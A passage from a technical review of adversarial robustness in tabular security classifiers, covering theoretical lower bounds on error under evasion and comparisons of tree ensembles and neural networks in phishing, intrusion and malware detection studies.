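- One flags a site if its domain is new. No site can evade it for one unit, so $\alpha = 0$ and the median MEC is 4.
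- One flags a site if either feature is suspicious. The attacker has to fix both, so $\alpha = 0$ and the median MEC is 5.

The median rises from 1 to 5 although the features and prices stay the same, and the last model even uses the cheap feature. The more robust models may raise more false alarms, for example on new businesses, but false alarms are not part of the proposition.

In the phishing experiment with all 30 features, the median MEC was also above the floor, at 2 against a $c_{\min}$ of 1, and $\alpha$ was 0.31. These measurements cover only four models, all trained in the ordinary way. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts well, even if it is easy to fake, so it isn't surprising that all four had the same weakness. A model trained to resist evasion could have a much lower $\alpha$.

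### Ignoring a feature and removing it

A defender can produce the model that uses only domain age in two ways. They can delete the certificate column before training, or keep it and train a model that never uses it, such as a logistic regression that gives it a weight of zero or a tree ensemble that never splits on it. If the two models use the other columns in the same way, they produce the same output for every possible website, so an attacker faces the same problem.

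Ignoring a feature is therefore the same as removing it, even though ignoring it sounds like a choice of model and removing it sounds like feature design. The stronger claim of Allagan and colleagues could be defended by counting every model that ignores a feature that attackers can easily change as a change of features, but that would make the claim true by definition.

Hardening a feature means keeping it in the model but preventing the attacker from changing it to evade the model. For example, the defender can take a site's age from its registration record instead of from a date printed on the page.

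### Pairs that no classifier can separate

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use pairs of examples to derive a limit that doesn't depend on the classifier. Suppose an attacker can alter a malicious row until it matches a benign row in every column. Any classifier must give both rows the same label, so it makes at least one error on the pair, either missing the attack or raising a false alarm.

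Take 10 phishing sites and 10 legitimate ones, with two features: the length of the web address in characters, and the age in months according to a date on the page. A phisher can change the length by up to 10 and the stated age by up to 12. Five of the phishing sites can match a legitimate site:

| Phishing site | Length, age | Legitimate site within reach | Length, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 60, 2 | L1 | 52, 2 |
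| P2 | 40, 1 | L2 | 40, 9 |
| P3 | 85, 3 | L3 | 80, 14 |
| P4 | 20, 0 | L4 | 28, 10 |
| P5 | 25, 1 | L4 | 28, 10 |

The other five phishing sites cannot match any legitimate site, and no phishing site can match the other six legitimate sites. The table contains four pairs with no site in common, such as P1–L1, P2–L2, P3–L3 and P4–L4. Each pair forces a separate error, so every classifier makes at least 4 errors on these 20 sites. P5 does not raise this minimum, because a classifier that wrongly flags L4 as phishing can catch both P4 and P5.

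If the defender hardens the age feature by taking it from the registration record, P2 to P5 can no longer match anything, because they differ in age from the sites they imitated. Only the pair P1–L1 is left, so the bound falls to 1 error in 20.

Some classifier achieves this minimum, by Kőnig's theorem. The theorem applies to a graph that links each phishing site to every legitimate site it can match. In any such two-sided graph, the largest number of linked pairs with no site in common equals the smallest number of sites that touch every link. Here that number is four, and L1 to L4 together touch every link. With those four sites set aside, a classifier can flag every row that any remaining phishing site can reach and clear everything else. It catches all the remaining phishing sites, whatever changes they make. It also clears all the remaining legitimate sites, because every link touches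 one of the four sites set aside, so no remaining phishing site can reach them. Its only errors are on those four sites.

Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, use this argument to calculate the best accuracy any model could reach on a table under attack. Their proof gives each row its own set of reachable rows, so it also covers attacks in which only malicious rows move, though in their experiments both classes could move. At a budget of a tenth of each feature's range, the attack didn't change the bound for one dataset, while on another no model could beat always predicting the majority class. Comparing models is uninformative at either extreme, so they propose using budgets in between. Even decision trees one or two levels deep sometimes reached the bound on the training data.

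The bound counts missed attacks and false alarms equally, but a defender usually limits false alarms. In the example, setting aside L1 to L4 gives four false alarms and no missed attacks. Setting aside P1, P2, P3 and L4 gives one false alarm and three missed attacks. If the defender tolerates no false alarms, the classifier must miss all five phishing sites in the table. With the hardened age feature, it misses only one. Hardening a feature can therefore help more at a fixed false-alarm rate than the total error count suggests.

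Removing the age column has no such benefit. All five phishing sites can still match the same legitimate sites on length, so at least four pairs remain, and new ones may appear among the other sites. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) show why this holds in general in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*. Classifiers that use only a reduced set of features are a subset of all classifiers, so the best of them cannot outperform the best classifier that uses all the information. Discarding information can create conflicts between examples but cannot resolve any. In neural networks for images, they found that layers that reduced the number of dimensions could make the network significantly less robust.

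Removing a feature that attackers can easily change can still help in practice, because trained models are rarely the best possible ones and may rely on that feature when they should ignore it.

### The general bound and the features that survive it

Counting pairs works for a finite sample. For whole distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Moving probability from a malicious row to a benign one costs nothing if the attacker can make the two indistinguishable, and costs 1 otherwise. If $C$ is the lowest total cost and the classes are equally common, then

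$$\text{minimum error} = \frac{1 - C}{2}.$$

In the example, four of the ten phishing sites can be moved without adding to $C$, so $C = 0.6$ and the minimum error is 0.2, or 4 in 20. Hardening the age feature raises $C$ to 0.9 and lowers the minimum error to 0.05. Some classifier attains the minimum, both here and in general, but it may not belong to the family the defender is using. For a restricted family such as logistic regression, the formula therefore gives only a lower limit on the error.

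Bhagoji and colleagues also solve the case of two bell-shaped classes, which shows what happens to individual features. Suppose the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the class averages differ by $D_i \ge 0$ on feature $i$. In their setting both classes move. If only the malicious class moves, by up to $\varepsilon_i$ on feature $i$, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{minimum error} = Q\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \max(D_i - \varepsilon_i,\, 0)^2}\right),$$

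where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, and $\varepsilon_i = 0$ for features the attacker cannot change. A feature becomes useless once the attacker can cover the whole distance between the class averages.

Suppose there is one strong feature with $D = 3$ and 16 weak ones with $D = 1$, and the attacker can move each by 1. Without an attack, the minimum error is 0.6%. An attack on every feature makes the weak ones useless and raises the minimum to 15.9%. Protecting only the strong feature lowers it to 6.7%, while protecting only the 16 weak ones lowers it to 1.3%. The most predictive feature is therefore not necessarily the one most worth protecting, although protecting 16 features may cost much more than protecting one.

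A linear classifier can reach all of these minimums, but only with the right weights. When the attacker can change every feature, the best weights on the 16 weak features are zero. Logistic regression trained on plenty of unaltered data would weight each feature in proportion to $D_i$. Under the same attack, its error would be 27.4% even if the defender chose the best threshold afterward. The features account for 15.9 points of that error, and the other 11.5 come from how the defender trained the model.

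Bhagoji and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on images. They computed the bound for pairs of classes, using 2,000 images of each, and compared it with neural networks trained on attacked examples. The networks fell further short of the bound as the budget grew, and beyond a certain budget their training stopped converging.

Later work extends the calculation to other losses and more classes. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) uses the links between conflicting examples to calculate a lower limit on cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimizes. The calculation for a two-class detector needs only pairs of conflicting examples, but with three or more classes, conflicts can involve larger groups, which makes the calculation harder. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*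 (2023) therefore caps the size of the groups. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) covers a wide range of losses and notes that such a cap still gives a valid limit, though possibly a looser one.

A lower bound on error computed from a sample tends to underestimate the minimum error on future data. The best classifier for a sample does at least as well on that sample as the best classifier for the whole population, so the sample minimum, averaged over many samples, is no higher than the true minimum. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) prove that, under certain conditions on the data and the attacker's costs, the sample minimum's fluctuations around its own average approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. Their corresponding result for fluctuations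 around the population minimum applies only to a smoothed version of the problem.

The bound is probably most optimistic for wide tables. A malicious flow conflicts with a benign one only if the two already agree in every column that the attacker cannot change. With dozens of such columns, many of them continuous, a sample may contain no conflicts, and the resulting bound of zero errors is not evidence that a robust detector exists. Exact matches are more likely in the phishing table, because each of its 30 features takes at most three values. Counting the non-overlapping pairs in which one easy change turns a phishing site's row into a legitimate site's row would give a limit that holds for every classifier, but Allagan and colleagues do not report this count.

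## Changing the model while the features stay fixed

Lower bounds on error describe the best possible classifier for a set of features, but a defender has to choose among trainable models. Several recent experiments have trained different model families on the same features and attacked all of them. Their results for tree ensembles conflict sharply. In one, a random forest still detects 99.8% of attacked flows at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, while in another, a forest's accuracy falls from 99.98% to 26.8% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

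### Trees and neural networks on the same flows

Zaro trained four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017: a random forest of 100 trees, XGBoost with 300 trees, and two neural networks. One network, a 1D-CNN, slides small filters along the row of features. The other, an FT-Transformer, turns each feature into a short vector and learns which vectors to combine. All four detectors used the same 82 features and had a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Without an adversarial attack, each detected at least 99.9% of malicious flows.

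The attacker could change 42 of the features. In the attack that did the most damage to the networks, the attacker went through these features twice in random order, tried moving each one up or down by the full $\varepsilon$, and kept any move that lowered the detector's score. The table shows the share of attacked flows that each model still detected, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
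|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.4% | 94.6% | 66.7% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.3% | 90.9% | 18.7% |

Up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the choice of model changes the result by at most 9 points. The large gap appears only at 0.5, which Zaro treats as a stress test rather than a realistic attack. The 1D-CNN's result varied from 7.1% to 31.5% between training runs but was never close to the trees' results.

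Zaro also solved the exact evasion problem for the two tree ensembles, on up to 200 flows per attack family in each run. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the solver proved that no evasion existed for at least 98.8% of flows with the forest and 99.3% with XGBoost. Across all runs and both budgets, it found 55 evasions and left 49 flows undecided. There is no such proof for the networks, and a better attack on them could only widen the gap between them and the ensembles.

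Impossible rows don't explain the gap either. Depending on the attack and the budget, 74% to 93% of the altered flows were impossible because they broke an identity that links the features. But when Zaro repeated the query attack and recomputed the linked features after every step, detection at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ changed by at most 2 points for every model.

At budgets up to 0.2, the ranking was also the same after two changes to the data. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and tested on the rest, the forest detected 98.5% of attacked flows, XGBoost 98.2% and the 1D-CNN 80.3%. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a separate capture, they detected 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.3%.

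### Why these trees may have held up

The trees did unexpectedly well in Zaro. Zaro suggests this is because many of their splits use server responses and TCP flags, which the attacker cannot change, but does not check this. Such splits can protect a model, as in the earlier example where two of three trees split on a fixed feature.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. It measures how well a single threshold on each feature in CIC-IDS2017 separates malicious from benign flows. Seven features each reached more than 97% accuracy. Four of them describe the packets that the server sends back, such as their mean and maximum length, and Zaro's attacker could change none of those four. A tree ensemble could therefore detect most attacks with a few splits on these four features, though this doesn't prove that Zaro's ensembles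 did so.

The neural networks had the same server features and still failed at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so protected features help only if the model relies on them. A neural network's score usually responds a little to every input, so an attacker can add up small effects across the 42 controllable features, as with a linear model with evenly spread weights. Tree ensembles ignore most such small changes. If this explains the difference, trees trained on the controllable features alone, which Zaro did not train, should be much easier to evade.

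The cut-off may also have helped. When a model separates the training data almost perfectly, nearly all benign flows score close to zero, so a cut-off set for 1% false alarms can end up very low. If a forest's cut-off is 0.05, an attacker has to make almost every tree vote benign, while at 0.5 about half is enough. All four models had the same false-alarm target, so this cannot easily explain why the networks did worse than the trees. But setting the cut-off this way does make Zaro's figures look better than they would with each model's default cut-off.

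### Fifteen models under transferred attacks

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) compared many more models, including four implementations of gradient boosting. It used 6.3 million records from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several intrusion datasets in a common format. Alatawi ran eight attack algorithms against a neural network with two hidden layers, then gave the altered records to the other 14 models. The attacks altered the scaled features directly, and Alatawi describes no limit on which features they could change.

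Under attack, the reported recall (the share of malicious records that a model detects) was 0.87 for LightGBM, 0.69 for CatBoost, 0.65 for the random forest and 0.67 for logistic regression. LightGBM and CatBoost are both forms of gradient boosting. These figures understate the damage because they mix 205,224 attacked records with 230,879 unaltered ones. The recall on unaltered records is known, so the recall on attacked records alone can be calculated. The same calculation, applied to all 15 models, reproduces the average attack success rate of 56% that Alatawi reports. The published balanced accuracy also implies a false-alarm rate for each model.

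| Model | Recall, unaltered | Recall, mixed | Recall, attacked only (calculated) | False alarms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 6% |
| Standard gradient boosting | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 2% |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 1% |
| CatBoost | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 1% |
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 16% |
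| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1% |

Rounding in the published figures could shift the calculated columns by up to about 1.6 points.

On attacked records, the boosted models range from 0.37 to 0.75. This 37-point spread is larger than the 25-point gap between their average and the random forest. Logistic regression scores about the same as the boosting average. A defender who knew only that a detector used gradient boosting could therefore have predicted little about how well it would withstand these attacks.

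Some of the spread reflects how readily each model flags traffic. LightGBM raised about six times as many false alarms as CatBoost or XGBoost, and a model that flags more traffic will also catch more attacked flows. Logistic regression's 0.55 is even less impressive because it flagged about one in six benign records. Among the models in the table with about 1% false alarms, the one-layer neural network did best, followed by XGBoost, CatBoost and the forest.

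The settings also differed. CatBoost and standard gradient boosting both used 100 trees of depth 3, but CatBoost had a learning rate of 0.03 instead of 0.1, so each of its trees made a smaller correction. LightGBM had no depth limit. Alatawi's comparison can't separate the effect of the implementation from that of these settings.

Alatawi computed the attacks on one network and transferred them to the other models. That network detected only about 18% of attacked records, while the one-layer network, which has a similar design, detected 68%. The attacks followed the first network's gradients, so a direct attack on the second might have done just as much damage. The boosted models' scores under transferred attacks are likewise an upper limit on their robustness to an attacker who targets them.

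The average over eight attacks also hides large differences between them. The median success rate over the models was between 82% and 88% for PGD, FGSM and DeepFool (an attack that estimates the shortest route across the boundary), but much lower for two other attacks. Adding more weak attacks would have raised every model's recall without making any model safer.

Alatawi also retrained the models with attacked records, which cut the attacks' average success rate from 56% to 25%. An ensemble of retrained LightGBM models cut it to 3%. Retraining therefore changed the success rate by more than the gap between most of the model families, but the test was easy because the attacked records in training and testing came from the same eight algorithms and the same network. A separate classifier identified the algorithm behind an attacked record with 97% accuracy, so the retrained models may have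 learned to recognize traces of these algorithms.

### A forest that fails at the smallest budget

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) recommends against random forests altogether. The paper compares a random forest with two neural networks on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million flows from a network of connected devices, each labelled as benign or as one of 11 types of attack. The network it calls a CNN has six fully connected layers and no convolutional filters. The other is an LSTM, which is designed for sequences but here received each flow as a sequence of length one.

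They attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD, using each network's own gradients. For the forest, they reused the rows computed against the CNN. The table gives accuracy over all 12 classes.

| Model | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.6% | 26.9% | 28.0% |
| CNN | 99.1% | 95.5% | 49.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
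| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 51.3% | 68.6% | 29.6% |

Raj and colleagues blame the hard thresholds in decision trees, which let a tiny change switch a row to another branch. They also argue that the models with the highest accuracy on unaltered data are the most fragile, but three models are very few for a general rule. Hard thresholds can't be enough to cause fragility either, because Zaro's forest and XGBoost also have them, and the exact search proved nearly all of the tested flows safe at a nominal budget 50 times larger.

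The forest seems to have failed for a different reason. Almost any small shift in some important feature was probably enough, and the direction hardly mattered. Rows designed to fool the CNN did little harm to it at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ but made the forest fail, although an attack normally works best on the model it was computed for. Raising the budget tenfold did no further harm. Raj and colleagues also report that the CNN was the most robust to random noise, which fits this explanation.

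Some of their 30 features could explain this, including the source and destination ports, the timestamp, and a flow ID that the researchers converted to an arbitrary number. In a staged dataset, particular machines launch particular attacks at set times, so a forest could score 99.98% largely by learning when the attacks took place. If the timestamps have a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 moves a flow by about 14 minutes, which may be enough to take it out of an attack's time window. A detector that depends on the capture date would fail on later traffic even if no one tried to evade it. Zaro removed all of these columns before training.

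Under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the forest had an accuracy of 26.8% and a weighted F1 score of 0.116, a measure that combines missed detections and false ones. Benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so a model that labeled every flow benign would score almost the same, with an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 of 0.114. The forest probably labeled nearly everything benign, although Raj and colleagues write that its classification of benign traffic also failed, which doesn't fully fit this explanation.

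### XGBoost with every feature open to attack

Nassiri and colleagues compared XGBoost with TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two neural networks that are pretrained on other tables and classify a new row using labelled examples supplied with it. Each model received 2,000 labelled rows. The attacker queried a model for its probabilities, trained a small network to imitate it, ran PGD on that network and tried the resulting rows on the original model. The attacker could change every feature.

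As a control, the researchers added random noise of the same size. On CIC-IDS2017 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the attack changed more of XGBoost's predictions than noise did, by 38.5 percentage points. On N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from devices infected with botnets, the difference reached 52.0 points at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ on the same data, the attack changed 64.7% of predictions and noise changed 26.1%.

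The noise control matters most for TabICL. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack's success rate was 35.1 points higher than that of noise at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, but only 0.6 points higher at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A high attack success rate can therefore mean that a model is fragile to any disturbance.

The attack's largest advantage over noise was similar against all three models within each dataset, between about 35 and 39 points on CIC-IDS2017 and between 51 and 54 on N-BaIoT. It varied more between datasets than between models. However, the peaks came at different budgets, so the models could differ a lot at any one budget. On N-BaIoT at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, for example, the attack had almost no advantage over noise against TabICL.

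Before training, the researchers deleted the seven features that separated the classes almost perfectly on their own, which they suspected were shortcuts. These included the four server features that may have protected the trees in Zaro's experiment, and the attacker could change every feature that remained. The same kind of model was nearly impossible to evade in Zaro's experiment and easy to evade in this one, though both used versions of the same dataset.

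### Testing the possible explanations

The four intrusion studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Zaro | Alatawi | Raj and colleagues | Nassiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable features | 42 of 82 | No limit described | No limit described | All 75 |
| Scaling before the attack | Logarithm, then standard deviation | Range from 0 to 1 | Standard deviation | Standard deviation |
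| Attack on the trees | Queries and exact search | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer from an imitation |
| What counts as a failure | Malicious flow called benign | Malicious flow called benign | Any wrong class out of 12 | Any changed prediction |
| Tree ensembles under attack | Almost unaffected | Lose a quarter to two-thirds of detections | Forest collapses | XGBoost often evaded |

Differences in attack strength can't explain the conflict. An unsuitable attack can make trees look robust, but the most favourable result for trees comes from the only study that used an exact search. The least favourable comes from a transfer attack, and a stronger attack on the forest of Raj and colleagues could not have raised its score.

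The use of 12 classes explains little of the forest's collapse. In a 12-class test, mistaking a port scan for an operating-system scan counts as an error, even though the defender still gets an alarm. But the forest's score nearly matches that of a model that calls everything benign, so most of its errors were probably real evasions. The definition of an error may matter more for Nassiri and colleagues, who also count benign flows that the model starts to flag, even though these don't help an intruder.

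Scaling probably explains much of this. Suppose flow durations have a standard deviation of 20 seconds. Without a logarithm, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ allows a change of 0.2 seconds, which is negligible for a long download but could make a 0.2-millisecond port-scan flow about 1,000 times longer. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ multiplies a typical feature by only about 5, so for short flows the budget of 0.01 may allow the larger change. It could also make a short duration negative, and Raj and colleagues describe no step that prevents this. Scaling to a range from 0 to 1 creates a similar problem, because one enormous flow can set the range for all the others.

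Small shifts like this harm a tree when many flows sit close to a threshold, as they do when a feature is near zero for one class and slightly above zero for another. If a neural network responds smoothly to the same feature, its output would hardly change. In that sense Raj and colleagues are right that the shape of a tree's boundary matters, but how often it matters depends on the scaling and on which features the attacker can change.

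The number of features the attacker can change is the other likely cause. The trees did well where the attacker could not change nearly half the features, and badly in all three studies where the attacker could apparently change all of them. This is only a correlation across four experiments, which also differ in their data, training sets and cut-offs. A direct test would be to rerun the exact search on Zaro's trained models with the attacker allowed to change all 82 features. Rerunning it with only the original 42 changeable features, but with a budget measured in plain standard deviations, would show the effect of scaling. None of the four studies changes these conditions one at a time.

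The evidence doesn't yet support a general ranking of forests against neural networks, or of forests against gradient boosting. Zaro found forests and gradient boosting nearly equal, Alatawi's forest did worse than every boosted model, and in the experiments by Rajhans and Khawarey the order changed with the dataset.

### Robustness and unseen attacks

A detector that withstands changes to known attacks may still miss a new type of attack. Zaro tested this by removing one attack family at a time from the training data, retraining every model, and measuring how many of the missing family's flows each model detected at the same 1% false-alarm target. The families were denial of service (DoS), distributed denial of service (DDoS), port scans, password guessing, botnets and web attacks.

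| Model | Lowest detection of attacked known flows, ε ≤ 0.2 | Average detection of unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The forest and XGBoost are equally robust to evasion but differ by 36 points on unseen families. A perturbed flow stays close to the known attack it came from, while a new family can lie anywhere in the feature space, including among benign flows. The gap is clearest for password guessing, where the forest detected 57.3% of flows and XGBoost only 4.2% when that family was missing from training.

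Model family accounts for only part of this gap. XGBoost ranked unseen attacks above benign traffic about as well as the forest did. The area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking across all cut-offs, was 0.966 for XGBoost and 0.963 for the forest. XGBoost fell behind because the unseen attacks didn't score above the most suspicious 1% of benign flows. Zaro also retrained both ensembles to name the attack family instead of only separating malicious from benign. XGBoost's average rose to 52.7% and the forest's fell to 67.0%, so changing the training labels closed more than half of the gap.

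Chance also had a large effect. The forest detected more than 80% of unseen port-scan flows in two training runs and less than 26% in the other three, with the same settings but different random samples. The averages also give botnets and web attacks the same weight as the larger families, although they had only 221 and 32 test flows per run. Over the four larger families, the forest's lead was 23 points. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, it was 12 points, with the forest at 83.3% and XGBoost at 71.0%.

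For a defender choosing between these two ensembles on this kind of data, the forest's ability to detect new attacks is a better reason to prefer it than its robustness to evasion.

### Tables from other fields

Intrusion datasets are unusually easy to classify without an attack, which may distort comparisons between models. In *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information*, Hazard, Resnick and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a harder set of 27 classification tables, where accuracy without an attack averaged around 80%. The researchers work for Howso, and one of the six models is Howso's own product, which predicts from similar past cases.

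The attack finds the $K$ training examples most similar to a row and looks for a misclassified row within the region those examples define. This keeps the altered row close to real data without requiring anyone to specify which features an attacker controls. A larger $K$ gives the attack more freedom.

| Model | No attack | K = 1 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.742 | 0.684 |
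| XGBoost | 0.834 | 0.691 | 0.633 |
| LightGBM | 0.835 | 0.717 | 0.619 |
| Howso | 0.819 | 0.737 | 0.596 |
| Decision tree | 0.783 | 0.641 | 0.564 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.436 |

Logistic regression was less accurate than the boosted models on unaltered data but more accurate under both attacks. XGBoost and LightGBM stayed within 3 points of each other and swapped places when $K$ changed. Here the difference between model families exceeded the difference within boosting, the reverse of Alatawi's result. The nearest-neighbours model, which predicts from the labels of the most similar training examples, ranked best at $K = 1$ and worst at $K = 3$, so even rankings averaged over 27 datasets depend on the attack.

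Howso's own model did not come first in either test, so bias in its favour is less of a concern. The comparison is still limited because it includes no random forest and its attack ignores how difficult or expensive each change would be for a real attacker.

*TabAttackBench* (He et al.) covers more attacks, with five attack algorithms, four models and 11 datasets. The attacks it reviews, such as FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, need gradients, so they are unsuited to trees. The benchmark also counts any misclassification as a successful attack. That makes sense for credit scoring, where an error in either direction can do harm, but a detector's robustness to evasion depends only on malicious inputs that pass as benign.

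### Differences within and between families

The table below compares the results in percentage points. "Within boosting" is the gap between the best and worst gradient-boosting implementations, and "between networks" is the same gap for neural networks. The other columns subtract one model family's result from another's, using the average where a study tested several models of a family, so a positive number favours the family named first. A dash means the study did not make that comparison. For Alatawi, the figures use the calculated recall on attacked records, and the attacks directly targeted one of the two networks. The row for unseen families measures detection of new attacks, not evasion.

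The random forest beat neural networks by 57 points in Zaro's stress test but trailed them by 63 points in the test by Raj and colleagues. No fixed property of random forests could explain both results. Alatawi's data are the only intrusion results here that include several boosted models. In those data, the choice of implementation, settings and cut-off within boosting mattered more than the choice between boosting and a forest. Hazard and colleagues found smaller spreads, but these are averages over 27 datasets, and averaging can cancel out large differences on individual datasets.

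| Test | Within boosting | Between networks | Forest minus boosting | Logistic regression minus boosting | Forest minus networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaro, query attack, ε = 0.5 | – | 48 | +0.5 | – | +57 |
| Zaro, unseen families | – | 3 | +36 | – | +52 |
| Alatawi, transferred attacks | 37 | 50 | −25 | +1 | −14 |
| Raj and colleagues, FGSM, ε = 0.01 | – | 10.5 | – | – | −63 |
| Hazard and colleagues, K = 1 | 2.6 | – | – | +3.8 | – |
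| Hazard and colleagues, K = 3 | 1.4 | – | – | +5.8 | – |

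## Changing the features in network and malware detection

Studies that compared model families on fixed features produced different rankings. Other studies have kept the models fixed and changed the features. Most of these change more than one of the choice, encoding, scaling and number of features at once, which makes it harder to tell why robustness improved.

### Malware files with 40 features or thousands

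A static malware detector examines a program file without running it. EMBER, a widely used feature set for this task, describes a Windows program with several thousand numbers, including histograms of byte values. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) compared EMBER with 40 features they chose by hand because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to change. These include the number of sections in the file, the number of functions it imports, and signs of tampering such as a missing signature. Off-the-shelf tools can add a section to a program, but removing an import requires the source code, which a criminal who rents malware may not have.

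They trained six models on each feature set, using 12,000 malicious and 12,000 legitimate programs. For each combination of model and feature set, they took 200 malicious files that the model detected and ran eight attacks on them. The attacks altered the files themselves without breaking them, and used only the detector's output. Robustness in the table is the share of these files that the detector still caught under all eight attacks. In the two monotone models, increasing a feature's value can never make a file's score less suspicious.

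| Model | AUC, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, EMBER | Robustness, 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.6% | 89.9% | 82.0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 94.6% | 81.0% | 98.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 97.5% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 99.0% |
| Monotone gradient boosting | 92.7% | 76.2% | 73.5% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 83.7% | 0% | 93.5% |

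The least robust model on the 40 features beat the most robust model on EMBER. Excluding nearest neighbours, the models differ by 10.5 points on EMBER and 1.5 points on the 40 features, while changing the features improved each model by 17.5 to 28.5 points. Each test used only 200 files, so the EMBER figures are uncertain by about 5 or 6 points either way. This makes the ranking of the neural network and the forest unreliable, but the effect of the features is too large to be due to chance.

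Nearest neighbours shows that model choice can still matter a great deal. On EMBER, it was 71.5 points less robust than the next-worst model.

The loss in detection depended heavily on the model. AUC fell by less than 2 points for the forest and the ordinary neural network, by about 5 for ordinary boosting and nearest neighbours, and by more than 16 for the monotone models. Gimenez and colleagues consider the forest on the 40 features the best compromise, and only 3 of 200 files evaded it. But AUC averages over all cut-offs, so a small drop can hide a larger loss of detection at the low false-alarm rates that a working detector needs. The comparison also doesn't hold the false-alarm rate fixed.

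Going from thousands of features to 40 changes both which features the model uses and how many. A second test by Gimenez and colleagues helps separate these effects. Using 1,033 attacked files, they kept only the EMBER features that no attack had lowered. This left more than 40% of the features in five of EMBER's eight categories, so the table probably still had far more than 40 columns. The forest and both boosted models then resisted every attack, and the forest's AUC was 95.2%, slightly better than with the 40 features. Which features are removed therefore seems to matter more than how many remain.

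Both results may overstate robustness to new attacks. The automatic selection relied on examples of the kind of attack used in the test, and some of the 40 features directly detect traces that such attacks leave. An attacker who knew the 40 features could add sections and imports until an ordinary forest misclassified the file. Training on attacked files was an alternative to changing the features, and it brought models on the full EMBER set to about 95% robustness with no loss of AUC.

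### Flow features of different kinds

Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection*, used two feature sets of almost the same size. One had 24 timing features, such as the gaps between packets and the length of idle periods. The other had 26 features for CIC-IDS2017 and 22 for HIKARI-2021, chosen by combining five measures of how well each feature predicts the class. They also used a later version of each dataset.

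They trained a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a boosted model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. The attack learns which values and combinations of values are typical of each class, then alters malicious flows within those limits for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the share of malicious flows detected after ordinary training.

| Data | Features | No attack, all models | Forest, attacked | XGBoost, attacked | LightGBM, attacked | EBM, attacked |
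|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 24 timing | 88–89% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 26 selected | 98% | 45.8% | 8.2% | 33.3% | 12.4% |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | 24 timing | 99.8–99.9% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | 26 selected | >99.9% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 24 timing | 14–24% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 22 selected | 14–25% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
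| HIKARI-2021, improved | 24 timing | 72% | <0.1% | 0.2% | <0.1% | 14.9% |
| HIKARI-2021, improved | 22 selected | 74% | 5.5% | 51.4% | 49.4% | 40.1% |

On the original CIC-IDS2017, the selected features improved detection under attack by 8 to 46 points. They also improved detection of unaltered flows and cut the false-alarm rate from about 3% to about 1%, so the models did not gain robustness by flagging more traffic. Nineteen of the 26 selected features still describe timing. The other seven include the destination port, connection flags and payload sizes, and at least some of them must account for much of the gain.

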